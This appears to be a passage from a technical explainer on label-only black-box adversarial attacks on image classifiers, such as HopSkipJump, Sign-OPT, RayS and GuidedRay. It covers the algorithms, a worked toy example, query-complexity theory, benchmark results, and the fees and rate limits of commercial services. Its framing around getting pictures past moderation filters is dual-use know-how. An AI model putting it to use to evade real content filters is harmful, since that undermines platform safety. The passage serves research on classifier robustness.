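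Bisection needs few queries even at high precision. At the precision used in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), it takes 26 queries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, bisection finds one of the crossings, which may not be the closest.

The other operation checks whether the boundary is closer in a new direction, using one query instead of a whole bisection. The program has already found the boundary 5 away in the direction of (4, 3), so it checks the point 5 away in the new direction. At (3, 4) the filter passes the picture, so the boundary must be closer that way. At (4.8, 1.4) it blocks the picture, so in this example the boundary is further away. The result shows which direction is better but not by how much.

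### Five label-only programs

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues checks each step with a single query and keeps the step only if the label is still wrong. From a misclassified input, it takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original input unchanged. If it keeps that step, it then tries a small step towards the original.

The program also uses the answers to set the length of its steps. At a small enough scale, almost any boundary looks flat, and about half of random sideways steps from a flat boundary should land on the far side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the program shortens them, but if half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the steps towards the original in a similar way, and stops when their length is close to zero.

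A rejected step tells the Boundary Attack little except that its steps may be too long, although it also shows which way not to go. OPT, from Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, gets more out of its queries by changing what the program searches for. It looks for the best direction from the original, instead of the best picture. For a direction θ, let

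g(θ) = the smallest distance λ > 0 at which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ gets the wrong label.

The label jumps from one value to another, but g usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so finite differences work again. The program turns θ slightly by a random amount u, measures the boundary distance again, and computes

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

where β is a small number, 0.005 in the experiments. It averages this over 20 random turns and moves θ so as to shorten the distance. To avoid missing a nearby crossing, OPT first walks outwards from the original in equal steps until the label changes, and only then bisects. Later measurements begin near the previous distance. Even so, each of the 20 turns needs its own bisection, so one iteration takes hundreds of queries.

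Sign-OPT replaces most of those bisections with single checks. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, reasoned that the program doesn't need to know how much each turn changes the distance, as long as it knows whether the distance shrinks. For n random directions rᵢ, the estimate of the best turn is

v = (1/n) · Σ zᵢrᵢ

where zᵢ is +1 if the check returns the wrong label, meaning that the boundary is closer, and −1 if it doesn't. (The paper defines the signs the other way round and subtracts the result, which comes to the same thing.) Each direction now takes one query. The program still needs bisection to measure the distance after it has turned, and a few more queries to decide how far to turn.

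The researchers also tried a more exact method, searching for a vector consistent with all the answers, but it performed about the same as the simple average.

HopSkipJump uses the same formula but applies it to a candidate on the boundary. It places n probes a tiny distance from the candidate in random directions, and zᵢ is +1 for a probe on the far side and −1 for one on the near side. The minus sign reverses the direction of the near-side probes, so every term in the sum points towards the far side. The sideways parts tend to cancel, leaving an arrow roughly at right angles to the boundary. The program moves the candidate along this arrow, then bisects back towards the original.

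Cheng and colleagues compared the two programs and found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended slightly closer to the original.

*RayS* (Chen, 2020) was designed for tests that limit the largest change to any colour value. Under such a limit, the best perturbations often change every value by the full amount, some up and some down. RayS therefore searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, rather than estimating a direction. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture, and measures the distance to the boundary. It then reverses the signs in one half of the list of colour values, keeps the reversal if the boundary is now closer, and does the same with the other half. It repeats this with quarters, then eighths, and so on. Neighbouring pixels often need the same sign, so reversing large blocks can make quick progress early on.

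### One iteration by hand

HopSkipJump is the easiest of these programs to follow on the toy filter, which passes a picture when b is at least 3. The original picture is at (0, 0) and the starting picture is at (8, 6). One query confirms that the starting picture passes, and the eight bisection queries described above then move the candidate to (4, 3).

The program now probes 0.5 away from the candidate, (4, 3), in four directions. A real search draws the directions at random, but these four keep the numbers simple.

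| Direction rᵢ | Point queried | Answer | zᵢ | zᵢrᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (3.7, 3.4) | pass | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (4.4, 3.3) | pass | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (3.6, 2.7) | block | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (4.3, 2.6) | block | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The last column sums to (0.4, 2.8), and dividing by four gives the estimate v = (0.1, 0.7). The true perpendicular to the boundary points straight up, so the estimate is about 8 degrees off.

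HopSkipJump sets the length of its move to the current distance divided by √t, where t is the iteration number. In the first iteration the length is 5, which takes the candidate to (4.71, 7.95). One query confirms that this point passes. If the filter had blocked it, the program would have halved the move until the result passed. The candidate is now 9.24 from the original, further than before, but the line back to the original is steeper and meets the boundary at a closer point. Bisection along this line takes eight more queries and brings the candidate to (1.78, 3.01), at a distance of 3.50.

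| Step | Queries | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the starting picture passes | 1 | 10 |
| Bisect towards the original | 8 | 5 |
| Probe four directions | 4 | 5 |
| Move and check | 1 | 9.24 |
| Bisect towards the original | 8 | 3.50 |

The smallest possible distance is 3, so the round's 22 queries cut the excess over that minimum from 7 to 0.5. Bisection uses 16 of them. With a real picture, probes use most of the queries, because four directions give very little information about a space of 150,528 dimensions. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first iteration and increases the number in proportion to √t, where t is the iteration number, so it uses 200 in the fourth.

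The program also corrects for a small error that doesn't show up in the toy example. Bisection always ends slightly on the far side, so more than half of the probes tend to pass. To correct for this, the program subtracts the average of the zᵢ from each zᵢ before adding them up, which makes the estimate less noisy.

### Faster ray search and help from surrogates

Methods that search over directions from the original, such as OPT and Sign-OPT, are known as *ray search*. In December 2025, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, kept Sign-OPT's way of estimating a direction but changed where the program makes the estimate. Their ARS-OPT maintains a second direction, m, which accumulates earlier moves. Each iteration blends the two directions,

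θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm

and estimates the best turn at θ̃, which is roughly where the search is heading, instead of at θ. The program then updates both directions. This kind of lookahead has long been a standard way to speed up searches that have a gradient.

PARS-OPT adds surrogate models to the search. In 2019, Suya and colleagues failed to steer a search with a surrogate's gradient because that gradient was almost perpendicular to the target's. PARS-OPT first measures on the target how much the boundary distance changes along the surrogate's direction, then weights that direction accordingly. Measuring a useless direction takes some queries, but the direction then has little influence on the move.

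The table gives several methods' average distance from the original on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception-v4 and Swin are the two target models. Prior-OPT is an earlier method that uses surrogates but doesn't look ahead. ARS-OPT-S is a version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions from a smaller space of 9,408 dimensions.

| Method | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
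|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S, no surrogate | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

Lookahead helped targeted tests a lot, especially on Swin. It helped untargeted tests less, and on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. Surrogates greatly improved the untargeted results but barely affected the targeted ones at 20,000 queries. Searching a smaller space worked well in all four columns and doesn't need a surrogate.

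Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method converges faster than Sign-OPT. After T iterations, its excess distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T², rather than (ln T)/T. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, with a single valley. Real classifiers may not satisfy this assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

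### Choosing the first direction

Most work on label-only search is about improving a direction the program already has, but two papers from 2026 examine how the program finds that direction in the first place.

RayS starts by brightening every colour value, whatever the picture shows. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a program that derives the first direction from the picture itself, without using any queries. The program cuts the picture into blocks and measures how much of each block is broad shading and how much is fine detail. It then draws a random pattern based on this mixture and on how sensitive classifiers are to each of the two. The researchers prove that the pattern should match the signs of the true gradient better than a random start does.

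Liu and colleagues also change how the search divides the picture. RayS cuts its list of colour values into equal blocks, so a block can contain both values that should go up and values that should go down. Reversing the whole block then helps in some places and hurts in others, and the program may learn nothing from the query. The new method keeps connected regions of its first pattern together. They report that it beats earlier label-only methods, particularly when few queries are allowed.

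A good first direction matters more in a targeted test, where it has to lead to one particular label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) starts with a picture that already has that label. For each colour value, the program notes whether this picture is higher or lower than the original, which gives a list of +1s and −1s that RayS can use as a direction. The list leaves out the size of each difference, so the ray usually misses the picture and may never reach the target label. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the directions made this way reached the target label, compared with 0.5% of those made from unrelated pictures.

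GuidedRay therefore makes many versions of the target picture by rotating it, cropping it, shifting its colours or adding noise. It turns each version into a direction and checks one point along it with a single query. RayS then starts its search from the first direction that works.

The variety of the versions matters more than the quality of each one. An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared sets of 200 directions. At least one direction worked in 73% of the sets when the directions were all similar, and in 98% when they were very different from one another. A single direction had about the same chance of working in both cases (38% and 40%). Similar directions tend to fail together, so testing more of them doesn't help much.

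With one target picture and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 40.2% of ImageNet pictures. The best competing methods reached 69.5% and 35.5%. In the ImageNet test, every colour value could change by up to 20% of its range, four times the limit in the NES experiments, so the alterations may be easy to see. On CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of pictures, though no competitor exceeded 1.3%. In untargeted tests on ImageNet, it was no better than RayS.

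The paper reports that the single-query check accepted 47.2% of ImageNet directions, but a scan of 200 points along each such ray found that only 10.1% reached the target label anywhere. This discrepancy may arise because the scan kept colour values within their normal range, while the check as described does not. If so, some of the accepted directions relied on images that no real service could receive.

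### Where the search breaks down

A label-only search needs a starting point. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT can start from any picture with the right label, so they have trouble only if the tester has no such picture. Methods that search only directions made of +1s and −1s fail more often. With 10,000 queries and one target picture for each ImageNet picture, GuidedRay found no working direction for 58% of the ImageNet pictures. With ten target pictures for each, this fell to 25%. RayS, which uses no target picture, found no working direction for any of the ImageNet pictures.

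Both kinds of search work poorly when small changes to a picture barely affect the score. Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods create a plateau around each picture, where the score hardly changes until it suddenly drops. A program that compares scores on the plateau gets differences close to zero and has no direction to follow. Randomness in the classifier causes a similar problem, because two scores for the same picture can differ by more than the change the program is trying to measure.

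Label-only search avoids the plateau by working at its edge, but feedback can be flat there too. If the candidate is slightly off the boundary and the probes are shorter than the gap, they all return the same label. The average of the zᵢrᵢ is then just an average of random directions. HopSkipJump therefore ties the length of its probes to the precision of its bisection.

A flat or misleading gradient can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, as happened with defensive distillation. Chen ran RayS on several defences whose developers claimed record robustness, and found that their accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, the most popular white-box attack. RayS needs much less access than PGD, but it doesn't depend on the gradient, which these defences had made flat or misleading.

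A search can also get stuck in a *local optimum*, a point that is closer to the original than any of its neighbours but not the closest overall. Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJump, given an exact gradient, settles at a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, but they don't prove that this point is the closest. The toy filter's straight boundary has only one such point, at (0, 3), but a curved boundary can have many. Chen and colleagues suspect that local optima are one reason HopSkipJump needs more queries for targeted tests, which start from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

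How often a search gets stuck in a local optimum is unclear. Brendel and colleagues found that the choice of starting point made little difference to the Boundary Attack in untargeted tests. A tester who suspects a local optimum can search again from a different starting point, but the second search requires more queries.

### Inputs that change in jumps

These methods all assume that the program can change an input by any amount, however small. Emails and software can't be changed this way. For example, a word is either in a message or not, and there is no message halfway between two others.

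Bisection still works with a small adjustment. Suppose that adding or removing a total of 1,000 words would turn a blocked message into one the filter accepts. The program lists these changes in some order, makes the first 500 and sends the result. If the filter still blocks the message, the program makes the next 250 changes, and if the filter accepts it, the program undoes the last 250. The program keeps halving the step this way, and after about ten queries it has two messages that differ by one word and get different answers. A different order would probably lead to a different pair, so the program may have to try several orders.

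Direction estimates are harder to adapt, because a program can't add a hundredth of a word to a message. The Square Attack and RayS carry over more easily, since a program can add or remove a group of words and keep the change if it helps. But both methods save queries on images because neighbouring pixels tend to behave alike. Changing words in groups would probably save fewer queries, because neighbouring words in a dictionary have no such connection. The program also needs a way to identify changes that preserve the message's meaning or the software's function, which it can't get from the filter's answers.

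Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no useful gradient even for someone who can read all their parameters. OPT can still attack them because the distance to their boundary can change smoothly with the direction. Cheng and colleagues found barely perceptible adversarial examples for a classifier built from such trees. The researchers could change its inputs by arbitrarily small amounts, which is impossible with discrete inputs, so discrete inputs are a separate problem.

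Pictures saved in an ordinary file are also discrete, because each colour value can take only 256 levels. After eight halvings, the two ends of a bisection differ by less than one level in every value. Rounding then determines which picture the classifier receives, so the other 18 queries of a 26-query bisection add very little.

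## Why so many queries are needed

HopSkipJump needed only 22 queries to get close to the nearest passing point of the toy filter, but it usually needs thousands for a real photograph. Each answer gives very little information, and a photograph can change in far more ways than a picture made of two numbers. Some programs also have to compare success rates, which takes many trials because random variation can obscure a small difference.

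### How much one answer reveals

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A filter that returns only "pass" or "block" therefore gives at most one bit per query. A series of q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so a program can't distinguish more than 2^q candidates. Picking one candidate out of a million therefore takes at least 20 queries.

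A predictable answer gives less than one bit of information. If the filter has a 90% chance of blocking a picture, the answer gives 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it gives 0.08. Label-only programs therefore send queries close to the boundary, where either answer is likely, but the answers don't always split evenly. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries got the same answer, which limits the average to 0.63 bits per query.

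For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, RayS has 150,528 signs to set. If every list of signs were equally likely, finding the right one would take at least 150,528 yes-or-no answers. RayS often succeeds with a few hundred answers, so it can't be finding every sign. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that getting the signs right for only the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That is still at least 30,000 signs, but RayS needs fewer answers because it reverses signs in whole blocks.

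A confidence score can reveal more than a label does. A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. It usually carries much less, because a small change to the picture often leaves the rounded score the same. A label from a classifier with 1,000 classes can also carry up to ten bits, but a targeted search uses only whether the label matches the target, which is at most one bit.

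### Why the number of dimensions matters

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT estimate a direction from n random probes. The *cosine* between the estimate and the true direction measures how good the estimate is, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they point the same way. With a cosine of 0.02, a very small step along the estimate brings 2% of the improvement that a step of the same length in the true direction would.

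We can calculate the expected cosine by assuming that the boundary is flat near the candidate and that the program draws each of a probe's d coordinates from the standard normal distribution. If we rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along the true direction, the classifier's answer depends only on the sign of the probe's first coordinate.

- Along the true direction, every probe contributes a positive amount, because the program reverses the probes that fail. The average contribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so n probes add up to about n√(2/π).
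- In each of the other d − 1 directions, contributions are as likely to be positive as negative, and they mostly cancel. The remainder is typically about √n in each direction, or about √(nd) in all of them together.

Dividing the useful part by the total length gives

cosine ≈ n√(2/π) / √(2n²/π + nd) = √(2n / (2n + πd)),

which is close to √(2n/(πd)) when n is much smaller than d.

| Dimensions | Probes | Cosine | Angle from the true direction |
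|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100 | 0.02 | 89° |
| 150,528 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 78° |
| 150,528 | 79,000 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.24 | 76° |

Xu and colleagues prove a similar formula for perpendicular probes, where the expected squared cosine is (2(n − 1)/π + 1)/d. This gives cosines of about 0.02, 0.21 and 0.25 for the first, second and fourth rows. These are slightly higher because perpendicular probes don't overlap.

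HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first iteration, so its first estimate on a photograph of this size is about 89 degrees off, compared with 8 degrees in the toy example. Doubling the cosine of that angle takes four times as many probes.

Adding up probes is still far better than guessing. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 dimensions, and about 49 probes are enough for a cosine of 0.1. A program that drew whole directions at random would need about 47 million draws for an even chance of getting one that good. (Liu and colleagues' general bound comes to about 15 trillion, but only because they set an unknown constant in it to 1.)

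More detailed answers wouldn't help much with this problem. Even an exact score gives the slope only along the direction probed, so n scores leave d − n directions unmeasured. A program that knows nothing about the true direction in advance can then expect a cosine of at most about √(n/d). For the 224-by-224 photograph, a cosine of 0.2 takes about 6,000 exact scores, compared with about 9,900 labels.

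A poor direction also forces the program to take shorter steps, because most of each step goes sideways. For a smooth function, the best step along the estimate achieves only a fraction of the improvement that the best step along the true gradient would. That fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, about 2n/(πd). Matching one white-box step therefore takes about πd/2 probes, or 236,000 for this photograph, whether the program uses them for a few good estimates or many poor ones. In Xu and colleagues' guarantee for an idealised ARS-OPT, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy is also inversely proportional to the expected squared cosine. Looking ahead makes the search converge faster, but the total number of probes still grows in proportion to d.

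Real searches succeed with far fewer than 236,000 queries because useful changes to pictures have a coarse structure. A program can exploit this by drawing its probes from a *subspace*, a smaller set of directions such as smooth patterns. In a subspace with 1,000 dimensions, 100 probes give a cosine of 0.24, as in the last row of the table, but only if the true direction lies in the subspace. A random subspace of that size would contain so little of the true direction that the overall cosine would fall back to 0.02.

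### Telling a small improvement from chance

Some programs need many queries because they have to estimate how often a change works. A universal alteration, for example, fools the classifier on some pictures and not on others, so the program has to test it on many pictures. The label-only method that sends many noisy copies also estimates a rate, by counting how often the target label comes back.

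Suppose that one version of an alteration works on 10% of pictures and another on 12%. The standard formula for the number of trials of each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, n is about 3,840, so comparing the two versions takes about 7,680 queries. Smaller differences are much more expensive. Telling 10% from 11% takes almost 15,000 trials of each version, while telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200.

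The tester can save queries by trying both versions on the same pictures. In the best case, the new version works wherever the old one did and on another 2% of pictures. About 390 pictures are then enough, each sent twice.

A search program also doesn't need this much certainty at every step. It can use weak evidence, make some wrong moves and still improve on average. The tester needs the full number of queries to find out which of two finished alterations is better.

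Measuring a distance to the classifier's decision boundary takes far fewer queries than measuring a success rate. One more bisection query halves the error in a distance, whereas halving the error in a success rate takes four times as many trials. Seven bisection queries narrow a distance to less than 1% of the starting interval, while measuring a 10% success rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 trials. This is one reason many label-only programs search for a shorter distance to the boundary. However, if the classifier's answers are partly random, bisection has to repeat its queries and loses much of this advantage.

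### What theory can prove

The calculations so far apply to particular search methods. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries any method would need. Their tester has unlimited computing power and knows the kind of data, the right label for every input and the learning algorithm that produced the classifier, but not the training examples or any random choices made during training. After q yes-or-no queries, the tester must commit to a rule that alters every possible input by at most ε. The *query complexity* is the smallest q that lets some tester, with 99% probability, cause at least half as many errors as someone who knew the classifier completely.

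Their lower bound comes from counting sequences of answers. With q queries there are at most 2^q sequences, so the tester ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Let P be the highest probability that any single rule succeeds against a classifier trained on random examples. The tester's chance of success is then at most 2^q · P. If the tester may fail with probability κ, this gives

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

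The bound is high when training can produce many different boundaries and every rule works on only a tiny share of them. Głuch and Urbanke call this high entropy of the decision boundary. But the bound is logarithmic, so it grows slowly. If the best rule works on one classifier in a million, the bound is only 20 queries. Proving that a tester needs 1,000 queries would require showing that no rule works on more than about one classifier in 10^301.

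Głuch and Urbanke found such a case in the *nearest-neighbour* classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each label. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because the tester can learn almost nothing about the boundary's shape in one place from its shape elsewhere. (The proof requires the tester to cause a share 1 − λ of the possible errors, for some λ between 0 and 1, instead of half.) If the classifier separates the same data with a straight line, the tester can locate the line with two bisections, however many training examples there were.

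In their other main example, the data lie on two spheres with the same centre in d dimensions, and the classifier is a simple neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. For a simplified model of this network, they prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to d. They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect roughly d² queries to be enough. With 500 dimensions, the number needed would be between 500 and 250,000, ignoring constant factors.

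They also prove that, for some learning algorithms, attacking a more accurate classifier takes more queries. The attack needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries, where δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate and η is its error rate under the best possible attack. The constant C limits how much more likely an error can be at any one point near the data than on average. This bound is modest even for extremely accurate classifiers. In an earlier experiment with 500-dimensional spheres, a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, although small alterations could cause errors on half of the inputs. With C set to 1, the bound is 64 queries for this network and about four for a classifier with the same η and an ordinary error rate of 1%.

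None of these results covers the deep networks in the experiments below. They also concern a rule that must work across all inputs, while most testers want to alter one picture, which Głuch and Urbanke treat as a separate question. Their work gives good reason to expect that complicated, unpredictable boundaries require more queries, but it doesn't explain why altering a photograph takes 2,000 queries rather than 200.

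Proving that a classifier makes no mistakes near a given input can be even harder. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) studied how a user could certify a classifier by querying it in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. One query shows whether the classifier mislabels the input itself, but finding out whether it would mislabel any slightly altered version may take many more. For some simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is always enough, because the mislabelled region might be so small that any fixed set of queries could miss it. Certification is possible for families that have a finite *witness set*, a set of points whose labels show whether there is a mistake nearby.

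### Counts on research models

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and later programs cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They tested several programs on one ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, and counted any wrong label as a success. For each program, they measured the median number of queries needed to reach a given median distance from the original image.

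| Program | Distance to reach | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 |

The Boundary Attack's median of 4,555 queries is consistent with the figure of 100,000, because a median doesn't show how many queries the harder half of the pictures needed, and an ℓ2 distance of 10 is fairly generous. On a 224-by-224 photograph, that distance allows every colour value to change by typically six or seven steps on the scale from 0 to 255. OPT needed more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack in this comparison, although its developers presented it as query-efficient.

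RayS needed about an eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump when both had the ℓ∞ goal. OPT needed 30 times as many queries as RayS, but that comparison isn't fair because the two programs had different goals. The goal can change the number of queries substantially. On the same classifier, HopSkipJump needed twice as many for the ℓ∞ goal as for the ℓ2 goal.

The newest programs need even fewer queries. Liu and colleagues tested their program, DPAttack, on 200 ImageNet photographs. The classifier was again ResNet-50, but each colour value could change by 5% of its range, up from about 3% in the earlier tests. Each program could use up to 5,000 queries per photograph. ADBA is a successor to RayS that compares two directions at a time, and TtBA estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

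| Program | Pictures misclassified | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 21.0% | 149 | 210 |
| TtBA | 67.5% | 978 | 1,441 |
| RayS | 100% | 263 | 522 |
| ADBA | 100% | 102 | 249 |
| DPAttack | 100% | 39 | 180 |

The medians and averages include only successful searches, which makes weak programs look better. HopSkipJump seems to need fewer queries than RayS, but it failed on almost four-fifths of the pictures. Its success rate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, where it brought half of the pictures within a stricter limit in 3,591 queries. The two teams probably used different versions or settings.

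Averages can also be misleading because a few pictures use most of the queries. Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack on a large CLIP model, which learns from pictures and their captions. With up to 40,000 queries per picture, DPAttack succeeded on every picture, with a median of 103 queries and an average of 1,555. The easier half of the pictures therefore used at most about 3% of the queries. ADBA's median on this model was 518, five times its median on ResNet-50.

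Training a model against adversarial examples makes a bigger difference. With up to 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of pictures with the ordinary ResNet-50, but on 48.5% of ImageNet pictures and 21.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures with models trained this way. The median of 39 queries is for a model that is easy to attack.

### Comparing programs fairly

Query counts from different papers are comparable only if the distance measure, the permitted change and the target model all match. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 10 on ResNet-50 in 1,752 queries. In Xu and colleagues' tests, its average distance after 2,000 queries was still 44.5 on Inception-v4 and 45.9 on Swin. The models differ, Inception-v4 takes larger pictures, and an average gives more weight to the hardest pictures than a median does. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each difference contributes.

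Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *BlackboxBench* by putting 29 query-based programs into a common framework. They ran the programs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using targeted and untargeted goals and both distance measures. They report the success rate alongside the average and median query counts, so a program can't look good by succeeding only on easy pictures. In the untargeted label-only tests, a search that takes more than 10,000 queries counts as a failure.

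Label-only programs improved fairly steadily between 2017 and 2022, succeeding more often and with fewer queries. CISA, which uses a surrogate to help estimate the gradient, was the best of them in every setting. MCG, which also uses surrogates, was the best program among those that receive scores. The ranking favors CISA and MCG because they rely on a suitable surrogate, which not every tester has. RayS was the best of the label-only programs that try random changes and keep the ones that help.

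Some pictures caused nearly every program to fail or required a very large number of queries. Zheng and colleagues mapped the decision boundaries around easy and hard pictures and found that the hard ones were further from any boundary. This distance is a plausible explanation for the difficulty, but each map is a flat slice through a space of many thousands of dimensions, so a boundary could be close in a direction outside the slice.

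The number of queries also depended on the target model. The newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 usually required more queries per success than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. On the maps, the newer models had large, continuous regions for each label, while the older ones had fragmented regions with many boundaries close together. Many papers test on ResNet-50, so their results may underestimate how many queries a newer model would require.

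The choice of pictures matters less if there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one picture from each class, and got similar results on all five. Results for individual pictures varied widely, even within a class, so a test on 20 pictures could easily give a misleading average.

### What brings the number down

Testers need fewer queries when they permit a larger change to the input. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted test on Inception-v4, Sign-OPT's average distance was 48.2 after 2,000 queries, 23.3 after 4,000, 11.1 after 8,000 and 8.8 after 10,000. Halving the distance took about twice as many queries, and ARS-OPT followed almost the same pattern. A tester who can accept twice the distortion can therefore expect to use about half as many queries, at least in untargeted tests like these. Targeted searches didn't follow this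 pattern. Doubling the queries from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced Sign-OPT's average distance in the targeted test from 27.5 to 16.3, a drop of less than half.

Searching a well-chosen subspace can save even more queries. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller space, such as one of smooth patterns. On Inception-v4, it reached an average distance of 8.1 in 4,000 queries, while HopSkipJump was still at 11.7 after 10,000. DPAttack applies the same idea to signs, grouping the 150,528 signs of an ImageNet photograph into about 6,000 to 20,000 connected regions, depending on block size.

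A surrogate can help even when its gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's. For a photograph with 150,528 dimensions, a surrogate gradient whose cosine with the target's is 0.1 is as informative as about 2,400 random probes. In Xu and colleagues' tests on another CLIP model, ARS-OPT, which has no surrogate, succeeded on 30.7% of pictures after 10,000 queries. PARS-OPT, with two surrogates, succeeded on 48.7% after 2,000 queries and on 78.8% after 10,000.

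The targeted tests by Suya and colleagues showed that scores also make a large difference in practice. Better gradient estimates can't account for most of this difference, because exact scores reduce the number of probes by only about 40%. A program with scores probably benefits more from not having to spend most of its queries working back from a very different picture.

Testers can reduce the average number of queries per input by reusing one alteration on many inputs. Willmott and colleagues used 40,000 queries to find a universal pattern for ResNet-50, and it worked on about two-thirds of new pictures. If a tester adds that pattern to 10,000 pictures, the search averages four queries per picture, or about six per success. The remaining third still need their own searches.

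## What the queries cost

Some services charge for each query, many limit how fast a customer can send queries, and a platform may suspend users who keep uploading pictures that its filter blocks. For most searches on images, the fees are small and the wait is bearable. Suspension is a bigger problem, because existing programs send so many pictures that get blocked.

### Fees

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* what they paid to query three commercial language models that accept pictures. Their program sent 121 queries per picture. The last column below shows what 50,000 queries would cost at the same prices.

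| Model | One query | 121 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.00127 | $0.154 | $64 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.00171 | $0.207 | $86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.00176 | $0.213 | $88 |

These models aren't classifiers, and a moderation service may charge more or less, but their prices give a rough idea of the cost. At these rates, RayS's median of 328 queries on ResNet-50 would cost $0.42 to $0.58 per picture. The original Boundary Attack, with 100,000 queries, would cost $127 to $176. Only the largest searches are very expensive. Finding the universal pattern that makes ResNet-50 label pictures as ocarinas took 40 million queries, which would cost $51,000 to $70,000.

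Fees probably hinder researchers more than criminals, because getting one picture past a filter takes one search, while a reliable average takes hundreds. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the few earlier tests of label-only programs on commercial services used only three to five pictures each because of the price.

A tester can avoid some fees by sending queries to a local model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used queries to find which parts of a picture mattered most, and did the rest of the work on surrogates. When they sent the same 121 queries to a free model on their own computer, they paid no fees for the search, and success rates fell by only four to six percentage points. This wouldn't work for a program like HopSkipJump, which has to find the target's own boundary.

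### Time

Services that sell access usually cap the number of queries per second or minute. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the caps for three face-recognition services as of September 2025. The providers may have changed them since.

| Service | Limit | Time for 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free | 20 a minute | 42 hours |
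| Face++, paid | about 3 a second | 4.6 hours |
| Amazon Rekognition, operations on stored collections of faces | 5 a second | 2.8 hours |
| Azure Face, paid | 10 a second by default | 83 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, operations on single images | 25 to 100 a second, depending on region | 8 to 33 minutes |

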